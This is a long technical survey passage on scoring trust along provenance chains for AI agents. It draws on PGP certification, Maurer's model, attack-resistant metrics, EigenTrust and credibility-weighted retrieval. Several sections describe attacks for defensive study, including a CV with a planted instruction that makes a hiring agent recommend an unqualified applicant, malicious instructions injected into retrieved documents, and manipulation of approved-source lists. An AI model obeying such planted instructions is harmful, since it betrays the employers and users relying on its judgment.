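METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in METR's original set. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely moved. Even with that uncertainty, agents could not keep taking on longer tasks if they made permanent mistakes as often as before. An agent that made one such mistake per hundred steps would finish a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

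Agents can finish such tasks by making fewer mistakes or by repairing the ones they make. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action.

The product rule can include repairs if the designer treats a step and its check as one unit. Suppose a step is sound 90% of the time, and a check catches 80% of its errors and never rejects good work. When the check catches an error, the agent tries once more, with the same 90% chance of success. The reliability of the unit is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.972. A source with reliability 0.98 followed by five such units has a combined reliability of 0.850, up from 0.579 without the checks. The gain would be smaller if the second attempt tended to repeat the first one's mistake, or if the checker was a model prone to the same errors.

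It also depends on having something to check against. A failed test reveals an error in a program, and the gains in METR's update continued on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A summary that has lost the words "for brief periods" still reads well and causes no error message. To catch the omission, the agent would have to reopen the datasheet, which it can do only if it still has the link.

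## Several paths to one claim: lessons from public-key certification

The product rule gives the pump's datasheet path 0.838 and the forum path 0.513, but it cannot combine them. Cryptographers faced the same problem in the 1990s. People could receive a stranger's public key through several chains of acquaintances, and they had to decide how much to trust the key given all the chains together.

### Certificates and the PGP web of trust

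A digital signature is useful only to someone who has the signer's real public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or organization. If Alice has never met Bob, she can rely on a certificate that Carol signed for Bob's key, as long as Alice has Carol's real key and trusts Carol to check identities. If Alice lacks Carol's key too, a certificate signed by someone else may supply it. A series of certificates like this is called a certificate chain.

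Most websites get their certificates from organizations called certification authorities. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, instead lets any user sign any other user's key, and its users call the resulting network the web of trust. Each user decides whom to trust, fully or marginally, as an "introducer" of new keys. According to Jøsang, PGP by default accepts a key once one fully trusted introducer or two marginally trusted ones have signed it. GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, normally requires signatures from three marginally trusted introducers instead of two.

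This rule counts signatures regardless of where they came from. The GnuPG manual page describes the *marginals-needed* setting first as a number of people and then as a number of signatures, and the two can differ. Agrawal and Jutla, in *Utility Sampling for Trust Metrics in PKI*, point out that two marginally trusted keys may belong to the same person, who is then counted twice.

### Trusting someone to certify and trusting them to recommend

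PGP's labels cover only whether a person checks identities properly before signing keys. *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) added a separate kind of trust, in a person's judgment of who else is reliable. Alice trusts X at level 1 if she accepts X's certificates, and at level 2 if she also accepts X's recommendations of other certifiers. At higher levels, X can recommend people who recommend others, but Maurer expected trust to fade so quickly that a sensible system would use only a few levels.

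The model has two inference rules:

- If Alice has X's authentic key and trusts X at level 1, she can accept a key that X has certified for Y.
- If Alice has X's authentic key and trusts X at level 2, she can accept X's recommendation and trust Y at level 1.

A retriever copies text from a page, which resembles certifying, and chooses which pages to fetch, which resembles recommending. A test that compares the retrieved text with the original page measures only the copying. A retriever could copy 99% of claims correctly and still rank an unreliable forum above the manufacturer's site.

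The choice of pages matters less when the designer already has a value for the source, such as the 0.98 for datasheets. For an unfamiliar website, the retriever's ranking may be the only reason to believe the page. The designer then needs to know how often the retriever's highly ranked pages are correct, which the copying score doesn't measure. Maurer assumed that anyone trusted at level 2 could also be trusted at level 1. That is reasonable for people but not for software, since a search engine that ranks pages very well may come with an extractor that garbles tables.

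Some systems limit how long a chain of recommendations can be. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) describes a setting called trust depth, which works much like Maurer's levels. Suppose Alice gives Bob a depth of 2, and Bob does the same for Carol, Carol for Dave, and Dave for Ed. From Alice's point of view, Carol's depth is only 1, because Bob must pass on less authority than he received. Dave's depth is 0, so Alice accepts Dave's key but not the certificate he signed for Ed. Similarly, an agent that may choose its own sources need not also accept sources recommended by the web pages it chooses.

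It is also useful to limit trust by subject matter. *Modeling Public Key Infrastructure in the Real World*, by Marchesini and Smith, extends Maurer's model by giving each certifier a domain, the set of properties it may vouch for. Dartmouth College's certification authority can vouch for somebody's role at Dartmouth but not at the Department of Defense. Similarly, a pump manufacturer's datasheet is good evidence about its own pump but much weaker evidence about a competitor's. Marchesini and Smith also added dates to the model, because Maurer's rules let a user rely on a certificate even after its issuer has revoked it.

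One of Maurer's examples shows why the source of a recommendation needs checking. Alice has X's key but doesn't trust X. She trusts Y at level 2 and has what appears to be Y's recommendation of X, but her only evidence for Y's key is a certificate from X. If X is dishonest, X could have invented the key and written the recommendation without Y's knowledge. Maurer's rules therefore don't allow Alice to infer that she should trust X. An agent faces the same problem when a web page quotes a respected engineer praising that page and the quotation appears nowhere else.

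### Why step-by-step rules go wrong

A natural way to add numbers to these rules is to compute the confidence in each conclusion from the confidence in its premises. PGP's designers and several researchers had proposed roughly similar schemes. Maurer objected that the result generally depends on the order in which the rules are applied, that cycles can inflate confidence, and that a single number doesn't record which conclusions depend on each other.

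Circular reporting makes the problem easy to reproduce. Suppose a company wiki and an agent's notes both contain the claim that the pump tolerates 90 °C, copied from the same forum post, and the software starts by giving each copy a 0.60 chance of being right. It combines two reports by multiplying their chances of being wrong. If it counts each copy as confirmation of the other, both rise to 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.84. A second exchange raises them to 0.974 and a third to 0.999, without any new evidence about the pump.

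The order of updates also matters. If the wiki updates first and the notes then use its new value, the wiki ends the first round at 0.84 and the notes at 0.936. If the notes update first, the two figures swap.

Maurer's deeper complaint was that such numbers have no clear meaning. Earlier authors justified their formulas with arguments from probability, but nobody could describe a random experiment in which all the resulting values were probabilities. In the wiki example, the chance that the post is right is still 0.60, and it is hard to say what else the 0.999 could be the chance of.

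### Confidence as the probability of a derivation

Maurer kept the inference rules free of numbers and put all the uncertainty into the statements Alice starts with, such as "this is X's key" and "X is a trustworthy certifier". Each statement either holds or doesn't, and Alice gives a probability to each possible combination of statements that hold. Her confidence in a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations from which she can derive it.

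Probabilistic databases perform this calculation on provenance polynomials. A statement that two paths share is either present for both or absent for both, so the overlap needs no correction. A cycle can't inflate the result either, because going around it adds no new starting statement.

In Maurer's simplest example, Alice is 0.9 confident that she has X's key and 0.7 confident that X is a trustworthy certifier. X has certified Bob's key with a confidence of 0.8. All three statements must hold, so her confidence in Bob's key through X is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. A separate path through Y gives 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.612. If the starting statements are independent, at least one path holds with probability 0.504 + 0.612 − 0.504 × 0.612 = 0.808.

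Now suppose X and Y have both certified the key of a third person, Z, and only Z has certified Bob's. Alice's confidence in Z's key is 0.808, her trust in Z is 0.7, and Z's certificate for Bob has a confidence of 0.95. Her confidence in Bob's key is therefore 0.808 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.537. Computing a value for each path and then combining the two as if they were independent would give 0.606. However many people vouch for Z's key, Alice's confidence in Bob's cannot exceed 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

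Maurer also added evidence to the version with two separate paths, to see which additions helped.

| Evidence for Bob's key | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Path through X only | 0.504 |
| Separate paths through X and Y | 0.808 |
| The same, and X certifies Y's key | 0.825 |
| The same, and Y also certifies X's key | 0.828 |
| The same, and Y also recommends X | 0.838 |
| Three separate paths, with no cross-certificates | 0.906 |

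Three more statements between X and Y raised the confidence by 0.03. A new path through someone unconnected with either of them raised it by about 0.10, even though each of its three statements had a confidence of only 0.8.

In the pump example, the summarizer has the same role as Z, so the answer gets 0.873 rather than the 0.921 that fully independent paths would give. A designer with money for one improvement could look for a second owner's forum post, as reliable as the first and independent of it. This would raise the value to 0.889 if the same summarizer handled everything in one pass. Sending the two existing documents to two summarizers that fail independently would raise it to 0.921. The extra summarizer helps more than the extra post because most of the remaining risk comes from the summarizer.

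### Passing on evidence instead of conclusions

Alice can compute these values correctly only if the statements she receives are what they appear to be. Maurer therefore advised people not to certify keys whose authenticity they had merely derived. Suppose X has never dealt with Y but recommends Y because someone else did. Alice may have a policy of ignoring recommendations that indirect, but if X signs a plain recommendation of Y, she can't tell that her policy rules it out.

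For agents, the advice would be to share what they read and let each recipient draw its own conclusion. An agent that has found the datasheet and the forum post could store both claims, with their sources and the steps they passed through. If it stored only "confirmed: the pump tolerates 90 °C" under its own name, it could start another round of circular reporting. Following the advice makes the shared memory grow, and every agent has to repeat the calculation. The advice also doesn't apply when an agent has a first-hand observation to report, such as the result of running the pump's own diagnostic program at 90 °C.

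### Designing for dishonest parties

Maurer's probabilities suit people who make honest mistakes. Walfield declines to treat trust values as probabilities, partly because people reason badly about probability and partly because an adversary may never make a mistake and still lie whenever lying helps it. If somebody can choose which 5% of certifications a certifier with a reliability of 0.95 gets wrong, its errors are not random.

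Reiter and Stubblebine (1997), in *Toward acceptable metrics of authentication*, examined earlier ways of scoring sets of paths and used their failures to motivate principles for better ones. There are eight principles in all. According to Agrawal and Jutla, a score that follows them has these properties, among others:

- Users can build the model without first having to work out who owns each key.
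- The result is intuitive and relevant to the decision the user has to make.
- The calculation uses as much of the relevant information as possible.
- Misbehaving parties cannot manipulate the result.
- A computer can calculate the result efficiently.
- The result still means something when some information is missing.

The property about key ownership is the basis of an objection to Maurer's model that Jøsang repeats. Keys, rather than people, sign certificates. Maurer draws an arrow from X to Y when Alice holds a certificate "allegedly" signed by X, so the drawing already contains a claim about identity that Alice has yet to check. Jøsang considers this a fatal flaw, which seems too harsh because Maurer's rules don't let Alice use the certificate until she has derived that X's key is authentic. But the warning is useful to anyone who builds a provenance record. The record should contain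 the address from which the software fetched a page, not the company that the page names as its author.

In *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999), Reiter and Stubblebine proposed a measure that they thought met their principles. Everyone who signs a certificate also states an amount of money they will pay if the certificate proves false or the certified key is used to mislead someone. The score for a key is the amount the user is sure to be owed if the key is false, no matter who else in the network misbehaves.

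Agrawal and Jutla give an example in which three signers insure a key for 200, 600 and 100, or 900 in total. If the signer who promised 600 turns out to be a fraud, the user can claim only 100 from each of the two people who vouched for that signer, in place of the 600. The guaranteed amount is therefore 200 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 500. This is the value of the minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total insurance whose removal would separate the user from the key.

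Agrawal and Jutla complain that the guaranteed amount doesn't tell the user how likely a failure is or what the insurance should cost. Jøsang argues that a legal system able to enforce all these contracts would make the measure unnecessary. Nobody insures the sentences that a summarizer writes, so we can't use guaranteed amounts for agents, but we can still ask how much support for a claim would remain if the most important party were lying.

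### How many keys an attacker needs

In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) asked how many existing keys an attacker has to subvert to get people to accept a forgery, meaning a false pairing of a name and a key. They assumed that a useful measure must accept nearly all honest keys.

They considered two kinds of attack. In a node attack, the attacker steals a secret key and can sign anything with it. In an edge attack, the attacker only persuades the key's owner to declare that an untrustworthy key is a trustworthy certifier. For an agent, taking over a retriever would be a node attack. Getting a bad website onto the retriever's list of approved sources would be an edge attack. It exploits Maurer's second kind of trust and needs no break-in.

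The table shows how many keys the attacker must subvert and, for edge attacks, also how many false endorsements are needed. Each key in the network has certificates from d others. The factor α, usually between 0.5 and 1, accounts for certifiers who share some of their own certifiers.

| Measure | Keys, node attack | Keys, edge attack | Endorsements, edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
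| Maurer, simplified | 1 | 1 | d |
| Number of separate paths | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow, tuned for edge attacks | d | αd² | αd² |
| Best possible | d | αd² | αd² |

Under any measure, an attacker needs at most d keys for a node attack. The attacker can take over the d keys that certified an honest person, suppress their certificates for that person, and issue the same certificates for the forgery. The network then has the same shape as before, so a measure based on its shape must accept the forgery if it accepted the honest key. In an edge attack, the attacker must invent d false certifiers and obtain d endorsements for each, for a total of d² if no endorsers overlap. With ten certificates per key and α at 0.5, a forgery takes 10 stolen keys or 50 deceived owners.

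Maximum flow reaches these limits. It treats trust as water flowing from the user through a network of keys to the target key. Each key along the way can carry only so much, and the user accepts the target if enough water arrives. For example, each key might carry at most one third of a unit, while the user requires a full unit. An attacker who steals one key can use it to certify a thousand invented keys, and use those to certify a forgery. A rule that evaluates each path separately then adds up a thousand paths. Under maximum flow, those paths can still carry only a third of a unit in total, because they all pass through the stolen key.

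Levien and Aiken also gave keys close to the user a larger capacity. If each key could carry only a third of a unit, a user who has certified only two people could never receive a full unit. Raising the capacity of those two keys to a half solves this, but an attacker who steals both can then deceive that user. The stolen keys are of little use against anyone else. To resist edge attacks, they gave keys in the middle of the network a much smaller capacity, one eighth in an example where d is 3.

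The single stolen key in Maurer's row applies to the version Levien and Aiken tested, in which every certificate has the same probability and nothing represents the certifier's own trustworthiness. In the full model, Alice's trust in a certifier limits what that certifier can achieve, so she could block a lone dishonest certifier by demanding more confidence than she has in any individual. Twigg and Dimmock, in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, note that requiring several independent paths would also protect Maurer's model.

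They found a worse problem in measures that combine paths one at a time, including Jøsang's. His "consensus" operator merges two opinions by adding up the observations behind them, which is correct if the observations are separate. Eight good experiences and one bad one give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Counting the same nine experiences ten times raises the belief to 0.88 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.01. An attacker with one key can create enough paths to push the result close to any value they choose.

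Walfield's rules for Sequoia, a program in the same family as PGP, give a single path the lowest trust value on it and several paths the maximum flow through them all. A key needs 120 points for full acceptance, and a partially trusted introducer usually supplies 60. Two separate introducers of this kind are enough, but two paths through the same one still supply only 60 points in total.

The reliabilities in the pump example can serve as capacities in the same way. The datasheet path could carry 0.95 up to the summarizer and the forum path 0.60, but the summarizer lets only 0.90 through, so the answer gets 0.90. This value isn't a probability, and it is too high to use as one. The advantage of maximum flow is that additional documents, however many, can't push the value above the summarizer's own.

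These guarantees have limits that matter for agents. A thousand pages from one content farm are counted as sharing a bottleneck only if the provenance record shows that the farm produced them. Twigg and Dimmock point out that the count of d applies to a single forgery, and that an attacker who has obtained d keys may be able to reuse them for more forgeries with little extra effort. The network also needs enough separate certifiers. About 35% of the keys in the well-connected part of PGP's database had a certificate from only one other key, so users had to either reject many honest keys or accept the risk from a single stolen key. Many technical facts also have only one source. If only the manufacturer has measured the pump's temperature limit, combining paths cannot provide independent confirmation of it.

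### What counts as independent

Maurer distinguished paths that share a certificate from paths whose certifiers are merely similar, for example because they work for the same organization. The model handles shared certificates automatically, but for similar certifiers Alice has to supply the probabilities herself, including the probability that both are dishonest.

Two summarizers from the same model family are alike in this way. They are separate programs with separate log entries, but both may have learned from the same text to shorten "90 °C for brief periods" to "90 °C". The table shows the effect on the pump example if one summarizer handles the datasheet and the other handles the forum post, each with a reliability of 0.90. It uses the same correlations that Shao and colleagues chose for their three reports.

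| Correlation between the summarizers' failures | Items in 1,000 that both get wrong | Probability that at least one path is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.921 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 0.907 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.873 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second summarizer provides less than half the benefit that an independent one would. As the middle column suggests, a designer can measure the correlation by running both summarizers on the same thousand claims, checking the results against the originals, and counting the claims that both got wrong. Testing each summarizer on its own set would show that both have a reliability of 0.90, but not how often they get the same claim wrong.

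The count should also separate shared mistakes from different ones. If one summarizer wrongly writes 80 °C and the other wrongly writes 95 °C, their disagreement is a warning. If both make the same mistake, the danger is that the software will treat their agreement as confirmation. The test claims also have to resemble the ones the system will handle, because two models that fail independently on news stories might make the same mistakes on tables.

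Without such a test, people fall back on visible signs such as the developer's name. Raja's system, for instance, does not count two chains as independent if they share a model family. This precaution is sensible but all or nothing. It rejects two related models even if they rarely fail together, and it would accept two models from different companies even if both learned the same error from the same web pages.

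### The cost of an exact answer

Maurer's method can require a lot of computation. With n starting statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The example in which X certifies Y's key has seven statements and 128 combinations, but 30 statements would give more than a billion. Maurer reduced the work by listing the smallest sets of statements enough to derive the conclusion. Several of these sets can hold at once, so the calculation still has to add and subtract a term for every group of sets. For k sets there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms, which is 15 for four sets and over a million for twenty.

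One shortcut is to ignore some of the paths. Maurer notes that the result can then only be too low, which is the safer error. In the pump example, dropping the forum post lowers the value from 0.873 to 0.838. Ignoring paths is safe only if every statement supports the conclusion. If a dropped path contains a notice that the manufacturer has withdrawn the datasheet, the result will be too high.

Another option is simulation, in which a computer randomly decides whether each component is sound, according to its reliability, then checks whether the answer still has an intact path, and repeats this many times. Ten thousand repetitions would usually put the pump's value within 0.01 of the correct one, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network instead of exponentially. Maximum flow is also fast to compute, but its result can't be interpreted as a probability.

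None of these methods reduces the information that somebody has to supply. Maurer observed that a full description of how the parties' failures depend on each other grows exponentially with the number of parties. Twenty components have 190 pairs that a designer could test for shared failures, and over a million combinations of sound and unsound components. In practice the designer has to assume that most components fail independently and focus testing on the few pairs, such as two summarizers from one family, where that assumption is most likely to be wrong.

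## Weighted rules: averages, influence and decay with distance

A weighted average like AgentAudit's needs much less information than Maurer's method. It is quick to compute and easy to explain, but it can give a claim much more trust than its source deserves.

### Three averages and the pump

Suppose a chain has trust values r₁ to rₙ, and the designer chooses weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1.

- The weighted arithmetic mean is w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ.
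- The weighted geometric mean is r₁^w₁ × … × rₙ^wₙ, which uses the weights as exponents.
- An ordered weighted average sorts the values from highest to lowest and attaches the weights to positions in that order instead of to particular components. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean. Weights that favor the low positions give something in between.

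The table uses equal weights for both means. The ordered average has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, with the largest weight on the lowest value. In the last column, the extractor garbles four out of five tables.

| Rule | Path A (datasheet) | Path B (forum post) | Path A, bad extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.838 | 0.513 | 0.176 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ordered weighted average | 0.918 | 0.695 | 0.418 |
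| Geometric mean | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.561 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.943 | 0.817 | 0.693 |

The forum post is right 60% of the time, so path B can't be entirely sound more often than that. The arithmetic mean still gives the path 0.82 and the geometric mean 0.80, because the high scores of the scraper and summarizer make up for the post's low score, an effect called compensation.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. An average is never lower than the lowest value in it, and for a chain that value is the Fréchet upper bound. If the post gets half the weight and the two programs a quarter each, the arithmetic mean is still 0.76. It falls to 0.60 only when the post gets all the weight, which leaves the programs out of the calculation.

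An arithmetic mean can even make a longer chain look better. If path B went through ten more programs that each copy the text correctly 99% of the time, its mean would rise from 0.82 to 0.95, while the product would fall from 0.513 to 0.464.

The geometric mean is closer to the product rule. With equal weights it is the nth root of the product, so it ranks chains of the same length in the same order, and it is zero if any component is worthless. But taking the root removes the penalty for length, so a chain of ten equally good summarizers scores the same as a single one.

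### When compensation is legitimate

Averaging makes sense for separate estimates of the same quantity. If several thermometers measure the temperature of the water in the pump, readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. The average reading from four equally good thermometers with independent errors has half the typical error of a single reading. More precise instruments should get more weight. A thermometer with a typical error of 1 °C should count four times as much as one with a typical error of 2 °C.

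Nothing cancels when components work in series. If the forum user misread the thermometer, an excellent summarizer will pass on the wrong temperature accurately.

Averaging is also a poor way to combine two paths that support the same claim. The average of path A's 0.838 and path B's 0.513 is 0.676, so finding a forum post that agrees with the datasheet would lower trust in the answer. Each number is the chance that a particular path is sound, not an estimate of one shared quantity, and a second supporting path can only increase trust in the claim.

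### Scoring data from its provenance

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2008), in *Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance*, combined several kinds of evidence in one score. Their example is a set of reports about where a man named Chris was on a certain day. The method has five steps:

1. The software groups nearly identical reports and measures how much their paths overlap. Two reports that come from different airports but pass through the same two police stations have a path similarity of 0.67, because two of the three names match.
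2. It gives each source and intermediary a starting score, from which the reports get theirs.
3. It raises a report's score if others agree with it, but by less if their paths overlap. It then adjusts for conflicts, such as two names for one social security number.
4. It scores any conclusion that an intermediary drew from several reports.
5. It sets each provider's score to the average score of the data it supplied, then returns to step 3 until the scores stop changing.

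The measure of path overlap gives every name the same weight, so two three-step paths that share only their source get the same discount as two that share only a relay. For the pump, though, sharing a forum post that is right 60% of the time matters much more than sharing a scraper that works 95% of the time.

The adjustment for conflicts also needs correcting. Dai and colleagues meant a conflict to lower trust, but the printed formula adds a positive term, which would raise it.

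Compensation enters in step 4, where the score of a conclusion is:

(w × trust in the intermediary + average trust in the inputs) / 2

The weight w depends on what the intermediary did. Suppose one report places Chris in West Lafayette at 4 p.m. and another places him in Los Angeles at 7 p.m. An agent concludes that he took a plane, a conclusion that depends on both reports. If the agent and the first report each have a score of 0.95, the second report has a score of 0.10 and w is 1, the formula gives 0.74, whereas multiplying the three scores gives 0.09.

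Repeating the averaging makes the problem worse, because a weak claim gains trust each time a summarizer rewrites it. If a designer treats each summary as a new conclusion, a forum post with a trust score of 0.60 rises to 0.75 after one summarizer with a score of 0.90, to 0.83 after a second and to 0.86 after a third.

Dai and colleagues tested only the speed of the method, on artificial data. Preparing 50,000 reports took less than two minutes, and computing the scores took less than a second. They left it to later work to test whether the scores identify correct data.

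### Weights from measured influence

A designer could measure how much each input affected the output instead of choosing weights by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* outlines, but doesn't test, three ways to produce the graded labels it suggests in place of all-or-nothing ones. A system could use quantitative information flow, which estimates how much information the output carries about each input. It could remove or alter inputs and observe how the agent's actions change. Or it could trace the inputs through the model's internal workings.

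*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of quantitative information flow for language models. The software calculates how much small changes to the numerical representation of a passage would shift the model's predictions for the next token, and expresses the result in bits. In one example, a hiring agent should recommend only applicants with at least five years of experience. An applicant with two years has planted an instruction in the CV to recommend hiring at $200,000, and the agent follows it. The planted instruction has an influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the remaining text.

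If a system used these figures as weights, the planted instruction would get about two-thirds of the total weight. With a trust value of 0 for the instruction and 1 for everything else, the recommendation would score 0.34. An honest CV that barely affected the output would lower the score only a little. The minimum rule would mark the output as untrusted in both cases.

The measurement identifies successful attacks better than a simpler one based on attention, the weights a model uses internally to draw on earlier tokens. Štorek and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo runs by six open models, using the number of planted-instruction tokens among the five most influential to separate successful attacks from other runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their measure scored 0.75 and attention scored 0.56. The method needs access to a model's internals, but a small open model could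 substitute for a much larger one with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to the actual prompt, not what the model would have answered if a document had been missing or had contained the opposite claim. If ten reposts give the same temperature, changing one may barely affect the answer, so each may look unimportant even though together they determine it.

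Averaging influence over a whole sentence can also hide a decisive input. The datasheet might shape most of the words in "The pump tolerates 90 °C" while the forum post supplies the number, so a designer would have to measure influence on the number separately. High influence doesn't show that a passage is harmful, since a useful document should affect the answer. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to another language model, which decides whether to allow the action.

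### Decay with distance and EigenTrust

A designer who has no scores for individual steps can reduce trust by a fixed proportion at each step away from a trusted source. If each step keeps 90% of the trust, a claim five steps away keeps 59%. This is the product rule with the same reliability for every step, so it reduces trust as much for an exact copy as for a careless summary.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, built this kind of decay into a reputation system for file-sharing networks, where many users offered fake files. The algorithm gives every computer in the network, called a peer, one score that everybody uses:

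1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer and changes negative results to zero. It then divides by the total so that its ratings add up to 1.
2. The designers choose a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and divide the initial trust among them.
3. In each round, every peer hands out its current trust in proportion to its ratings, so the opinions of trusted peers count for more.
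4. A fixed share of all trust, a, goes back to the pre-trusted peers in every round. The new score of peer i is (1 − a)(c₁ᵢt₁ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a·pᵢ, where cⱼᵢ is peer j's rating of i, tⱼ is j's current score and pᵢ is i's share of the initial trust.
5. The rounds continue until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten in a simulation with 1,000 peers.

Trust decays with distance because each step away from a pre-trusted peer multiplies it by (1 − a). Returning trust in step 4 also limits groups of dishonest peers that rate only each other, because trust that entered such a group would otherwise never leave.

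In simulations where 40% of peers belonged to a dishonest group, about 87% of downloads were fake without the system and about 10% with it. Honest peers supplied fake files by mistake 5% of the time, so the system removed most of the avoidable fakes. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and warn that the method is compromised if one of them joins a dishonest group.

For an agent, the pre-trusted peers might be manufacturers and standards bodies. EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the network, so they show only how sources compare. As Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, two peers with equal ratings may both be excellent or both be mediocre. A designer therefore can't multiply an EigenTrust score by a summarizer's reliability. A peer with a bad record can also get a zero, the same as a peer nobody has tried.

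### Credibility-weighted retrieval

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes three ways to use source credibility when a language model answers from retrieved documents. The system can discard sources with low credibility before ranking, include credibility in the ranking, or give the model information about each source and leave the weighting to the model.

The simplest ranking method multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this on 120 health documents, and the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. In this test, the documents' metadata showed which sources had low credibility, but an attacker would try to hide that.

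In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum instead. Their system breaks documents into short statements, scores each one as 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility, and links the highest-scoring statements into chains of reasoning. They tested it on 1,000 questions that required combining facts from several documents, adding one false document per question. The table shows how often Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave exactly the right answer.

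| Method | Ideal credibility scores | Scores from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| Reducing attention to weak documents | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| Discarding weak documents | Not tested | 38.6% |

Ordinary retrieval scored 49.9% without the false documents and 19.3% with them. Part of ReliableRAG's gain came from its other features, since it still scored 37.8% without the credibility evaluation. With realistic credibility scores, it beat discarding weak documents by less than two points on one set of questions and by four to seven points on two others. Reducing attention to weak documents did worse than discarding them on all three sets. With weighting, a false document can still influence the answer if its credibility score is too high, while a strict cutoff at least removes the false documents that the scorer catches.

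*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) bases the weights on search rank. Each of 50 documents has 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The system draws two documents at random according to these weights, answers from them, and repeats this 20 times. It then looks for the largest set of answers that don't contradict each other. The researchers planted malicious instructions in one document and tested Mistral-7B, another small model, on questions about recent news.

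| Attacked document | Ordinary retrieval | Rank-weighted system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 72% |
| First in the ranking | 41% | 54% |
| Last in the ranking | 9% | 72% |

The system perfectly resists attacks on the last document because, with these weights, it has only about a 2% chance of drawing that document at all in 40 draws. It draws the top document about four times on average.

### Who can change the weights

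Shen and colleagues' scheme gives the first document about 175 times the weight of the last, so an attacker has a strong incentive to reach the top of the search results. The researchers consider that difficult because search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades. Reaching the top may be easier for an obscure question about a pump, because few pages answer it.

Relevance is easier to manipulate than credibility. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, a statement can make up for a credibility score that is 0.2 lower by being 0.3 more relevant. An attacker can try to raise the relevance score by copying the likely wording of the question. Multiplying the two scores limits this tactic, because a document with almost no credibility then ranks low however relevant it is.

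Reputation takes longer to acquire, but attackers can build it and then exploit it. In one simulation of EigenTrust, dishonest peers made up about a quarter of the network. They did the most damage when half of their files were genuine, which raised the share of fake downloads to 28%. The attack was more efficient when some peers supplied only genuine files and gave all their trust to partners that supplied only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, these attackers achieved around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each peer supplied both kinds of file.

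This tactic works because EigenTrust, unlike Maurer's model, assumes that peers who supply good files also give honest ratings. An agent that assumed the same could accept a recommendation for a dishonest site because the site recommending it has years of accurate pump data.

Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation. An attacker can create thousands of identities, take most of those downloads, and discard each identity after it sends one fake file. The researchers suggest making new identities harder to create, for instance by requiring a puzzle that only people can solve.

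Whoever writes the provenance record can influence the weights without changing the content. An intermediary can raise a claim's score by listing extra steps with high reliabilities if the rule is an arithmetic mean, or by leaving steps out if the rule reduces trust with distance.

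## Learned rules: estimating trust from past performance

A designer can check a few hundred of the pump extractor's past conversions against the original pages instead of guessing that it works 95% of the time. The reliability measured this way for a single source or step then goes into the product rule or Maurer's method. The composition rule itself can also be learned from past results. Given 1,000 checked answers, software can search for the function of the step values that best predicts which answers were right.

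A rule fitted to whole chains can detect shared failures that separate tests miss, such as an extractor and a summarizer both failing on scanned pages. But because the rule is fitted to a particular chain, it may need new data from the whole chain if a company replaces the summarizer. If the company instead multiplies separate scores for each component, it only has to change the summarizer's score.

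### Counting successes and failures

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn a track record into a probability. After r good results and s bad ones, the estimated chance that the next result will be good is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Seven successes and one failure give 0.80, and no results at all give 0.50. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is given the results. One success in two trials and 100 in 200 both give 0.50, but the typical error of the estimate is about 0.22 after two trials and 0.035 after 200. A system should therefore store the counts of successes and failures, not just the ratio.

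Two companies that have tested the same extractor can add their counts together, provided they used different documents. An agent should give less weight to a secondhand record, and Jøsang and Ismail discount such records with the recommendation formula from subjective logic. If an agent has had eight good reports and no bad ones from a colleague, and the colleague now reports 98 good results from a tool, the agent credits the tool with only 7.3 good results. This gives a trust estimate of 0.89, instead of the 0.99 that all 98 would give.

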